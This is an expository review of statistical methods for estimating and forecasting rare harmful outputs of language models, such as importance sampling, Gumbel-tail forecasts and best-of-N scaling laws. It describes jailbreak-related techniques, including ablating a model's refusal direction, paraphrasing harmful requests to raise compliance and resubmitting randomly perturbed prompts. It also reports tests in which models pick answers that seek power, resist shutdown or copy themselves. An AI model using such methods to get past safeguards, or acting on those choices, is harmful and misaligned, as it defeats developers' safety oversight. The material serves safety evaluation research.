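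Computing use is easier to measure, because every reply has a length. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a prompt makes a model write an extremely long or repetitive reply. Its method, RareTrap, keeps the prompts with the longest replies, generates variations of them, and again keeps those with the longest replies. It then multiplies the shares that pass each stage to get the estimate. If a tenth pass at each of three stages, and a fifth of the last batch passes the final threshold, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. With as few as 200 evaluations per estimate, Eshra and colleagues found severe cases in all 12 models they tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimates depended heavily on the prompts, which RareTrap assembles from random numbers and another model's vocabulary. Eshra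 and colleagues say the results are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment.

A fourth candidate uses the model's internal scores. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, with higher scores meaning higher probabilities. If the unwanted event is that a particular token gets the top score, the gap between that token's score and the highest score shows how close the model came. The gap can be measured for every input, and the event occurs when it is zero.

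Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried the simplest extrapolation from this gap, which was to fit a normal curve to its values on random inputs and calculate how often it would reach zero. The estimates were barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. So a measure can meet all three conditions and still give poor forecasts if the curve fitted to it has the wrong tail. The gap is also of limited use for safety, because a developer worried about a single token could filter it out.

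Most harmful replies are many tokens long. For these, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) considers a measure that would be ideal but is impractical to compute, the probability that a partly written reply will end in harm. Computing it exactly means summing over every possible continuation. GPT-2 Small, an early model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, has about 10⁴⁷ possible replies of only ten tokens. Training a second model to predict the probability is also difficult because the training data need examples of harm, which are rare. If the harm has a probability of one in a million, a million replies contain one example on average.

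### Elicitation probability

Before the model has written its first token, Yang and colleagues' ideal measure is simply the elicitation probability that Jones and colleagues use to grade queries. For a query x, let D(x) be the distribution of the model's replies to x, and let B(o) equal 1 if a reply o shows the behaviour. Then

p_elicit(x) = E[1{B(o) = 1}], with o drawn at random from D(x).

The term in square brackets is 1 for a reply that shows the behaviour and 0 for any other, so its average is the probability of the behaviour. Each reply is still either harmful or not, but the definition gives each query a value between 0 and 1, which can be very small if the model nearly always refuses. Elicitation probability measures only how often a query produces the behaviour. If B covers both insults and recipes for nerve gas, two queries with the same value can do vastly different amounts of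 damage.

The measure also takes a lot of computation, because a query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 produces only one harmful reply per 10,000 on average. In most of their experiments on dangerous chemicals and biological substances, Jones and colleagues therefore used substitutes that need less. One was the probability that the model writes a particular harmful sentence chosen in advance, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. Another was the probability of one informative keyword in that sentence, given the words before it. This also takes a single pass and gives higher values, but it only describes an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's reply. The closest substitute was the share of sampled replies that contain the keyword anywhere.

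The probability of a fixed sentence understates the risk, because a model can give the same information in many wordings. If it has 1,000 equally probable ways to give the instructions, each one has a thousandth of the elicitation probability. This would matter little when comparing queries if the understatement were by the same factor for all of them, but a query can easily favour one wording over another.

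Angell and colleagues measured elicitation probabilities by repetition. They sent 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, none of them disguised as a jailbreak, to five models with safety training. For each request they collected one greedy reply, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 10,000 replies sampled at random. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply:

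| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Ranking the models by a small test can therefore mislead. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request, and to more after that. The two columns also differ in how the replies were generated. A greedy reply is not a random draw, so a request with an elicitation probability of 30% can get a harmless greedy reply every time. Part of each increase would probably appear after a few random samples.

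The judge's errors matter much more with 10,000 replies per request than with one. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if the model never did anything wrong. If the judge's error rate were the same for every model in the table, the result for Olmo-3-7B implies that it could be no more than about 1 in 50,000, and errors alone would cause at most 18% of requests to be flagged. But the models phrase their refusals differently, so the rate may vary between them.

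### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues then estimated the same probabilities with far fewer replies. Importance sampling estimates a rare probability by sampling from a distribution where the event is common and reweighting the results. Here that distribution comes from a proposal model, an altered copy of the original that misbehaves more often. For k replies x₁, …, xₖ that the proposal model writes to a query c, the estimate is

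(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c).

In this formula, p is the probability that the original model writes exactly that reply, q is the same probability for the proposal model, and h is 1 if the judge finds the reply harmful and 0 if not. A harmful reply that the proposal model writes 100 times as often as the original has a weight of 1/100. The average of the estimate over the proposal model's replies is the sum of q × (p/q) × h over all possible replies. The q cancels, leaving the sum of p × h, which is the elicitation probability. This works only if the proposal model can write every harmful reply that the original can.

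For example, suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 times and the proposal model once in four, with every harmful reply 2,500 times as probable under the proposal model. Among 1,000 replies from the proposal model, about 250 are harmful, and each gets a weight of 1/2,500. The estimate is (250 × 1/2,500)/1,000, or 1 in 10,000, and its standard error is about 5% of that. A sample of 1,000 replies from the original model would contain no harmful replies about nine times out of ten.

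To build the proposal model, Angell and colleagues compared the original model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The average difference gives a direction associated with refusal, and partly removing that direction while the model writes makes it more compliant. The alteration has to be slight because the ratio p/q for a whole reply is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the ratio is 5% above 1 at each of 200 tokens, the product is about 17,000. To limit the ratios, they blended the altered model's token probabilities with the original's and used the altered model only for the opening of a reply, with the original writing the rest. They tuned the strength of these adjustments on a tenth of the requests.

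The estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues saw the same pattern for two milder faults, flattery and invented facts, and the reduction in replies was largest where the fault was rarest. But 10,000 ordinary samples are a rather coarse check. Ten harmful replies among them give an estimate of 1 in 1,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000. For much rarer events the ordinary sample usually contains no harmful reply, and the comparison left such queries out. The estimates go as low as 5 in a trillion, for Phi-4 on one request, and the experiment can't confirm a figure that small.

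Some of the lowest figures may be too low. Suppose that harmful replies with a total probability of 1 in 10,000 come in two equally probable kinds, and the proposal model produces the second kind only once in a million replies. A sample of 1,000 replies will miss that kind 99.9% of the time, and the estimate will be half the true value. In the other 0.1% of samples, a single reply has a weight of 50 and raises the estimate to about 500 times the true value. The average over many samples is still correct, but a developer has only one sample, and its estimate will nearly always be too low.

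Angell and colleagues note that the method needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so outside testers who can only query the model cannot use it. They also note that it needs a judge, that reweighting does not correct the judge's mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm the judge fails to recognise.

The savings let them test how much the wording of a request matters. They had Grok-3, another language model, rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. Some rewrites changed the estimated elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the estimate was about 1 in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and 19% for one rewrite of it.

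The highest of 25 estimates also tends to be the one with the largest upward error, so they checked the result with ordinary sampling. For 100 of the requests, they compared the original wording with the most dangerous rewrite and counted how many drew a harmful reply within 100 attempts. With the rewrites, the share rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

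An elicitation probability thus applies to an exact wording and gives little information about the request in general. A test set with one phrasing of each request can miss most of the danger. However, testing paraphrases would help a developer least if rewording never changed the outcome, and these models seem to be some way from that case.

### Estimating without finding an example

Work on this problem for language models started with Wu and Hilton, who studied a simpler setting. Their models always output the most probable token, so all the randomness comes from the input. They drew inputs from eight artificial distributions, such as random words of English or Spanish, and asked how often the model would output a particular token. For each combination of model and distribution, they picked 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and established the true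 values by running the model on more than 4 billion inputs. Each estimation method could then use only 65,536 runs, too few for most of these tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token, with activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find such inputs. The fit to the score gap is the crudest form of activation extrapolation. A better version splits the model's final internal activations on each input into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones, enough to include some very rare combinations.

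Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates in all three models, which had one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton still think activation extrapolation is worth pursuing, because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a harmful input. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can trace back to an input. Treating the codes as random still gives the probability of any particular code. The same difficulty in finding inputs could arise with a model that misbehaves only on a secret trigger.

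The ranking of the methods depends on the way Wu and Hilton scored errors. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, their penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits safety work, but it is infinite for an estimate of zero. Since several methods often returned zero, Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a developer could not make this adjustment without already knowing the probabilities it is trying to estimate. They designed a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

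They also proposed a new estimator that uses the score gap in a different way. It breaks one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones:

P(gap ≥ 0) = P(gap ≥ L₁) × P(gap ≥ L₂ | gap ≥ L₁) × … × P(gap ≥ 0 | gap ≥ Lₘ),

where L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₘ are intermediate levels below zero. The estimator starts with a population of activations, discards those with the lowest gaps, copies the survivors, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall back below the current level. If a tenth of the population passes at each of eight steps, the estimate is 1 in 100 million. RareTrap uses the same principle on prompts.

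Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, Parulekar and Liu's estimator did better than the method of artificial pairs on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the method of artificial pairs did better because it tends to overestimate. A cautious developer might prefer that bias, but it was observed on small models and doesn't guarantee that the estimate for a particular token is high enough.

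The chain also depends on an assumption about tails. Its random moves follow a distribution fitted to the model's activations, so the result is the tail probability of that distribution. Parulekar and Liu trace some severe underestimates to a mismatch between the distribution and the activations. They chose the heavy-tailed Student's t. A normal distribution had a typical penalty five times as high during tuning. Splitting an event into steps reduces the computation needed for sampling, but the estimator still relies on a fitted distribution to describe activations that no test input produced.

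### Estimators for whole replies

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied full replies to a fixed prompt. Their model, TinyStories-8M, writes simple children's stories, and the rare event was a story that is very hard to read. They measured difficulty with the automated readability index, which converts average word and sentence length into the reading age a text requires. To find such stories, they repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model rewrite the rest, and accepted or rejected the new version using a rule that favours extreme scores. Reweighting the accepted stories recovers the original probabilities.

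This method reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than 4.2 million ordinary stories did, using about the same number of generated tokens. Dorman and colleagues regard the far-tail estimates as probably right to within an order of magnitude, though the estimates still changed substantially when they doubled the length of the runs.

Many of the stories rated hardest to read repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, which the readability index counts as one very long word. The index is continuous and has a value for every harmless story, but its extreme values came from this failure rather than from difficult prose, just as extreme floods on a snowmelt river can come from hurricanes. A severity score for harmful replies could go wrong in the same way. Dorman and colleagues note that when a property is zero in nearly all replies, the analyst has to construct a smoothly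 varying proxy, using expert knowledge or a trained reward model.

Yang and colleagues' method does not need a graded scale to define the event. They train the proposal model to produce the rare event more often, and penalise it for drifting too far from the original. A smooth stand-in for the event guides the training but does not define the harm, so an imperfect stand-in only makes the method less efficient. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, using more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. Some of these events were defined by whether certain tokens appear in the reply. For those with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after counting the training. When Yang and colleagues ran Dorman and colleagues'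 method for comparison, it found no instances of events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

These are the best-verified results for very rare events in whole replies, but the errors are still large. On GPT-2 Small, with 128 samples per estimate and events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates typically fell within 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, a factor of about 16 either way. A program can also check whether these events occurred, whereas identifying harmful advice requires a judge.

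In a blog post of May 2026, Pernice and Aranguri used extrapolation instead of reweighting. They blended the token scores of Qwen 3 4B and a version with its refusal direction removed, in proportions set by a number α, where α = 0 is the unsafe version and α = 1 the original. On harmful prompts, once the compliance rate was below 50%, its logarithm fell roughly in a straight line as α rose. They measured the rate at blends where compliance is common and extended the line to α = 1. For instance, if the model complies with a prompt 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% at α = 0.8, the estimate for the original model is 0.1%.

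They tested this method, logit path extrapolation, on harmful prompts that the original model never complied with in 100 attempts. They split these prompts by whether the model complied at least once in 100,000 attempts, then scored each method by its chance of ranking a random prompt that the model did comply with above a random one that it didn't. Logit path extrapolation needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to reach the same score, and it beat importance sampling.

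That score depends only on whether the prompts are sorted correctly, not on the size of the estimates. A method that put every probability 100 times too low would score just as well, so the result is better evidence that the method can find the riskiest prompts than that its estimated rates are accurate. Pernice and Aranguri also used the unsafe version as the proposal for importance sampling without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. They acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold in other settings.

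All of these estimators concern one model and inputs that the analyst has specified, whether a single query or an artificial distribution. A developer also needs to know about queries that nobody has sent yet. Angell and colleagues took a first step with their rewritten requests. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

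1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewrites, and the formula gave a reliable approximation for the other 70%. But the random split put rewrites of the same request on both sides, so the other 70% were mostly new wordings of requests already tested.

They also used the observed shares without fitting a tail, so the formula assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst one in the test. Jones and colleagues avoid this with what they call the Gumbel-tail method, which extends the tail of the elicitation probabilities with a fitted line.

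## Forecasting the worst queries of a deployment from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, published the Gumbel-tail method in February 2025. It uses the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred or a few thousand test queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a much larger deployment. The method is named after the Gumbel distribution, one of the three limits that the theorem on maxima allows.

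The analyst converts each elicitation probability p into an elicitation score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The inner part, −ln p, is a large positive number when the behaviour is improbable and falls to 0 as p approaches 1. The second logarithm stretches that range over the whole number line, so a p of 0.0001 has a score of −2.2, a p of 0.5 has a score of 0.4 and a p of 0.99 has a score of 4.6. The analyst then takes the ten highest scores, estimates the survival function S at each one from its rank, and fits a straight line by least squares:

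ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S is 1/n, so −ln n = aQ(n) + b, which rearranges to

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula in this form. The corresponding equation in Jones and colleagues' paper has the opposite sign in front of b, which must be a mistake because the equation does not follow from the line before it.

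Since −ln p equals e^(−ψ), the line also fixes how the elicitation probability grows with scale. If pₙ is the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds, then

−ln pₙ = C·n^(−σ), with σ = −1/a and C = e^(b/a).

The quantity −ln p follows a power law in the number of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p by 10^(−σ), which brings p closer to 1.

Peaks-over-threshold with ξ fixed at 0 leads to the same formula. The return level for n observations is u + σ ln(nζ), where u is the threshold, here roughly the tenth-highest score, and ζ is the share of scores above it. It also rises linearly with ln n, with slope σ = −1/a. The two procedures differ only in how they estimate σ, since maximum likelihood would use the average excess instead of a least-squares line. Fixing ξ avoids estimating it from ten scores, which would give a standard error of about 0.32. Belzile and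 Davison advise keeping at least 20 or so excesses, which would rule out a sample this small.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries. The tenth-highest elicitation probability, which marks the top 1%, is 0.0001, and the highest, which marks the top 0.1%, is 0.001. If p is the elicitation probability, −ln p is 9.21 for the first and 6.91 for the second, so it shrinks by a quarter when the number of queries grows tenfold. If this pattern continues, −ln p for the highest probability falls to 2.91 at a million queries and 1.23 at a billion, which gives probabilities of about 5% and 29%.

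The line in this example has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4, so σ is 0.125. If the sign of b were reversed, the formula would give 99% at a million queries.

The next table shows how much the forecast depends on fixing ξ at 0. All three curves pass through both measured points and differ only in whether each further step in ψ is larger than, equal to or smaller than the one before.

| Queries in the deployment | Worst query if ξ = −0.2 | Worst query if ξ = 0 | Worst query if ξ = 0.2 |
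|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 5.4% | 51% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1.3% | 29% | over 99.9% |

If ξ = −0.2, the scores have an upper limit, and no query has an elicitation probability above about 1.5%. If ξ is 0 or more, there is no limit, so a large enough deployment would include some query that produces the behaviour almost every time. Ten scores are too few to tell which case is right, because values of ξ from −0.2 to 0.2 all lie within one standard error of 0.

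### What the line forecasts

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. The first is the worst-query risk, the largest elicitation probability among n queries, which they forecast as pₙ. In the example, pₙ is 5.4% for a million queries, so a user who found the worst query and kept resending it would need about 18 attempts on average to elicit the behavior.

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a stated level. To forecast it, the analyst solves the power law for n. For a level of 10%, −ln p is 2.30, a quarter of its value at the threshold for the top 1% of queries. Since σ is 0.125, the exponent is 1/σ = 8, and the forecast share is about 4⁸ times smaller than 1%, or one query in 6.6 million. With an exponent this large, an error of 10% in the fitted −ln p changes the forecast by a factor of about two.

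The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one output shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random. They use the measured values for the part of the distribution that the test covers, and the fitted line for values rarer than one in m, where m is the number of test queries.

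In the example, the aggregate risk over a million queries is above 99%, although no single query is expected to have more than about a 5% chance of eliciting the behaviour. Averaging the elicitation probability along the fitted line gives about five harmful outputs from the riskiest 1% of those queries. A little over half of these outputs would come from the top 0.1%, which a test of 1,000 queries hardly samples.

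### Forecasts for dangerous chemicals and pathogens

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues needed deployments small enough to measure in full. They chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents or techniques. For each, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 queries designed to draw out a piece of harmful information. They discarded queries that already contained the key term of the answer. They tested the rest on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models, which had not been trained to act as assistants.

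They then divided each pool of queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They made a forecast from each test set and compared it with the highest elicitation probability in the matching deployment set. In most of these experiments, p was the probability of one harmful sentence chosen in advance.

As a baseline, they fitted a normal curve to all the test scores and calculated the expected maximum of n draws from it. They call this the log-normal method because −ln p is log-normal when ψ is normal. The table gives the average error, in orders of magnitude, for this experiment and two others described below. An error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

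| Behaviour | Quantity forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a set harmful sentence | Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Writing a set harmful sentence | Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Giving the key term of that sentence | Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Choosing a misaligned action | Worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Choosing a misaligned action | Behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

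The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured value. The share was 86% when Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method is therefore usually fairly accurate but occasionally very wrong, and a developer with a single forecast can't tell which.

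For deployments of 10,000 queries, the average error fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000, while the log-normal error barely changed. With 100 test queries, the two methods were about equally inaccurate at that scale. The error did not grow much as the deployment grew, which is encouraging, but the longest forecasts had few independent checks because a pool of 100,000 queries provides only one deployment set of 90,000 for each substance and model.

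The gap between the methods was widest for behaviour frequency. Jones and colleagues made these forecasts only when the share of test queries above the stated level was less than 1/n for a test of n queries, as it is for a developer whose test looks clean. A normal curve fitted to all the scores slightly underestimates the highest ones, and behaviour frequency is so sensitive to this that the forecast is off by several thousandfold. Averaging the Gumbel-tail forecasts from many test sets halved their error, so about half of it came from which queries happened to be in the test.

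Underestimates are the more dangerous error in safety work. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal method in 72%. Jones and colleagues say that an unbiased method would underestimate it half the time. But a perfect estimate of pₙ would fall below the largest of n draws 63% of the time, for the same reason that the 100-year flood level has a 63% chance of being exceeded in a century. The Gumbel-tail forecasts therefore tended to be well above the quantity they were meant to estimate.

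Schwarzer and Niekum explain why the forecasts tend to be too high. Judging by one of the graphs, they think Jones and colleagues treated the highest of 1,000 scores as a 1-in-1,001 event, the second highest as 2 in 1,001, and so on. On a logarithmic scale, the top score is on average rarer than that. The ten plotted points span ln 10, or 2.30, but the true distance between the highest and tenth-highest scores averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/9, or 2.83. The same rise in score is therefore plotted over too short a distance, and the extrapolated scores climb too fast. Assigning different probabilities to the ranked scores would remove the average bias. A developer should not count on the bias as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores in the fit and on how far the forecast extends.

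### Sampled answers and misaligned choices

The probability of one specific sentence is only a rough proxy for the probability of useful help, so Jones and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with sampled answers. They collected 100 replies per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or 500 where harmful replies were scarce, and counted those that contained the key term. They kept only substances for which all 100 initial queries had elicitation probabilities below 0.5.

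For deployments of 1,000 to 10,000 queries, the forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would match the worst in the test. The average error in the probability itself was 0.17 according to the main text and 0.12 according to the appendix. When the worst query's probability exceeded 0.5 in deployment but not in the test, the forecast also exceeded 0.5 in 75% of cases.

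These results are the most realistic in the paper, but also the least demanding. With 100 replies, the smallest nonzero probability the experiment can measure is 1%, so it covers fairly common behaviour. Errors measured in orders of magnitude are also likely to be small when the true value is near 1. The experiment shows that the straight line can describe sampled answers, but it provides no evidence about queries with an elicitation probability of one in a million.

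The misaligned actions in the table come from a different kind of test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for assistants with various jobs and personalities. Jones and colleagues then asked the model being tested two-choice questions under each prompt, where one answer involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the model chose that answer. The system prompt is treated as the query here, so the forecast is about the worst prompt that any customer might write.

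The average error in the worst-query probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The error was 0.14 compared with 0.18 on the questions a developer would care about, where no test prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative. When Jones and colleagues combined ten questions into a single measure, the two methods did about equally well. They acknowledge that the question sets were small and synthetic, and that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does with more freedom.

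### Reasons to expect a straight line

Jones and colleagues justify the straight line partly by analogy with training. As developers use more computation to train a language model, the logarithm of its average loss falls roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the computation. This loss is the average of −ln p over the words the model should have predicted. Sampling more queries and keeping the most dangerous one is also a kind of search, so ln(−ln p) for that query might fall in a straight line against ln n.

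The analogy is loose because each training step builds on the ones before it, while each query is sampled independently. The analogy suggests the forecasting law itself, so it is a reason to try the law, but the evidence for the law has to come from the experiments.

Another argument for the Gumbel-tail method is the theorem on maxima, which allows the Gumbel form as one of three limits. But the log-normal baseline, which treats the score ψ as normal, has the same limit. Its maxima converge so slowly that the log survival curve still bends at realistic thresholds. The two methods differ in whether they treat the tail as already straight among the ten highest scores of a small test, and the theorem doesn't determine whether it is.

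For some measures, the tail can't follow a straight line forever. Suppose that, for every query, the model has 1,000 equally probable wordings for the same harmful fact. The probability of any one wording never exceeds 1 in 1,000, so ψ has an upper limit of −1.93. The total probability across all the wordings has no such limit. A line fitted to the probability of one wording could therefore overestimate the risk of that wording and still underestimate the risk of the harm itself.

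The forecast also depends on the choice of scale. An analyst could reasonably have used log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which also cover the whole number line, instead of ψ. A straight line in log odds through the two points of the worked example puts p for the worst query at 1% in 10,000 queries, 9% in 100,000 and 50% in a million, whereas the line in ψ gave 0.6%, 2.1% and 5.4%. Both forecasts use peaks-over-threshold with ξ = 0 on the same data. Jones and colleagues have some evidence for ψ, because forecasts on that scale worked tolerably well up to 90,000 queries, but they compared it only with the normal curve.

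### How far the tests reach

The longest forecasts ran from 100 queries to 90,000, just under three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues explain that testing the method at real deployment scale would require generating millions or billions of queries. They think the forecasts could extend that far because a billion queries is only slightly further along a logarithmic axis, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as far as they tested. In the worked example, the forecasts for ξ = −0.2 and ξ = 0.2 differ by a factor of about four at 10,000 queries and about sixty at a million, so a curve that looks adequate over the tested range can be badly wrong beyond it.

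The paper lists other limits. Its forecasts are single numbers without uncertainty estimates. The fit uses ten scores, so it depends on which queries happened to be in the test, and the test may be too small to reach the extreme tail. The test and deployment queries also came from the same pool, so the experiments don't cover users who change their behaviour or attackers who adapt to the model.

Schwarzer and Niekum have since tested the forecast independently on real user prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with a chatbot, and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which were Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion.

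In one example, a test of 250 prompts was used to forecast a deployment of 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. The example was chosen to show a large error, and it was the ninth-largest underestimate among 40 sets of prompts for that model. Beginning a reply with a swear word is also much milder than explaining how to make a poison.

The two studies erred in opposite directions, possibly because their queries came from different sources. Jones and colleagues generated the queries for each substance from one template, so the riskiest ones were probably similar in kind to the rest. Real prompts are more varied. If a rare kind of prompt is far more effective than the others and the test contains none, the fitted line describes only the common kinds, much as a flood record without a hurricane describes only snowmelt floods. Schwarzer and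 Niekum show that missing such prompts lowers the forecast, as does a tail heavier than exponential. Either effect can outweigh the upward bias from the plotting positions.

### The forecast belongs to one source of queries

Jones and colleagues found direct evidence that the line, including its slope, depends on the source of the queries as well as on the target model. They considered a red-teamer, someone who attacks a model to find its weaknesses, with a fixed budget and two models that could write the attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote better queries than Claude 3.5 Haiku, but they assumed it cost 10 to 100 times as much per query. In the case they plot, which uses the same target for both, Sonnet's queries had a higher worst-query risk than the same number of Haiku's, and their risk rose faster as the number grew.

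The forecast can then show which model to generate queries with on a fixed budget. Suppose Sonnet's queries have σ = 0.15 and cost ten times as much as Haiku's. On the same budget, Sonnet generates a tenth as many queries, which multiplies its −ln p by 10^0.15, or 1.41. Haiku is the better choice if, for equal numbers of queries, its −ln p is less than 1.41 times Sonnet's. In the plotted case, the forecast correctly favoured Haiku.

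Over 223 combinations of budget, price and test size, the forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, a modest gain over the 54% from always giving the more common answer. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Errors may partly cancel in these comparisons, because a bias that affects both forecasts equally does not change which one is higher. They would not cancel this way in a release decision, which depends on the level of a single forecast.

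The same dependence weakens Angell and colleagues' check on unseen queries. Their random split put rewrites of the same requests on both sides, so they tested the formula 1 − F(τ)ⁿ on requests they had already used to estimate F. A split by request would test whether the formula works for new topics.

Since F has no fitted tail, it also assigns zero probability to any query worse than the worst one used to estimate it. Because 70% of the queries were held back for checking, there was a 70% chance that they included the most dangerous one. This matters little at moderate τ, where F is estimated from plenty of data, but F leaves out the queries that matter most in a larger deployment.

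Replacing F with the fitted line fixes this, but assumes that the line continues. The chance that at least one of n queries exceeds τ becomes 1 − (1 − S(τ))ⁿ, where S(τ) is the forecast behaviour frequency, the fraction of queries that exceed τ. In the worked example, one query in 6.6 million exceeds an elicitation probability of 10%, so a deployment of a million queries has about a 14% chance of including at least one. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates of elicitation probability in the method of Jones and colleagues, which would replace the probability of one fixed sentence with the probability of any reply that a judge considers harmful.

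### Repeated attempts at the same request

Another set of forecasts concerns an attacker who makes many attempts at the same request. In 2024 Hughes and colleagues studied an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt, such as switching letters to capitals, and resubmits it until the model complies. Let A(N) be the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. They found that the curves for many models followed a power law,

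−ln A(N) ≈ cN^(−k),

where c and k are constants fitted to each case. This has the same form as the law for the worst query, but it describes a different quantity. A(N) is a share of requests and N counts attempts at each of them, whereas pₙ is the elicitation probability of one extreme query among n different ones.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, derived a law of this kind from an assumption about how requests differ. Suppose each request has its own probability θ of success per attempt and the attempts are independent. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Feng and colleagues assume that θ varies across requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter family of curves between 0 and 1. Averaging over that distribution gives, for large N,

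1 − A(N) ≈ cN^(−α),

where α is the parameter that controls how many requests have a θ close to 0. After N attempts, the requests still holding out are mostly those with θ below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution the share of such requests shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). When A(N) is near 1, −ln A(N) is almost equal to 1 − A(N), so the law of Hughes and colleagues follows, with k equal to α.

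The two kinds of forecast therefore depend on opposite ends of the distribution of probabilities. The worst-query risk depends on the few queries most likely to elicit the behaviour, whereas the speed at which the success rate approaches 100% over many attempts depends on the requests least likely to succeed on any one attempt.

For a forecast, Feng and colleagues measure the success rate after a small number n of attempts, estimate α from the number of successes on each request, and calculate

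1 − A(N) ≈ (1 − A(n))·(n/N)^α.

If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the share that has not succeeded after 1,000 attempts is 40% × 10^(−0.3), or 20%. The forecast success rate is then 80% at 1,000 attempts and 90% at 10,000.

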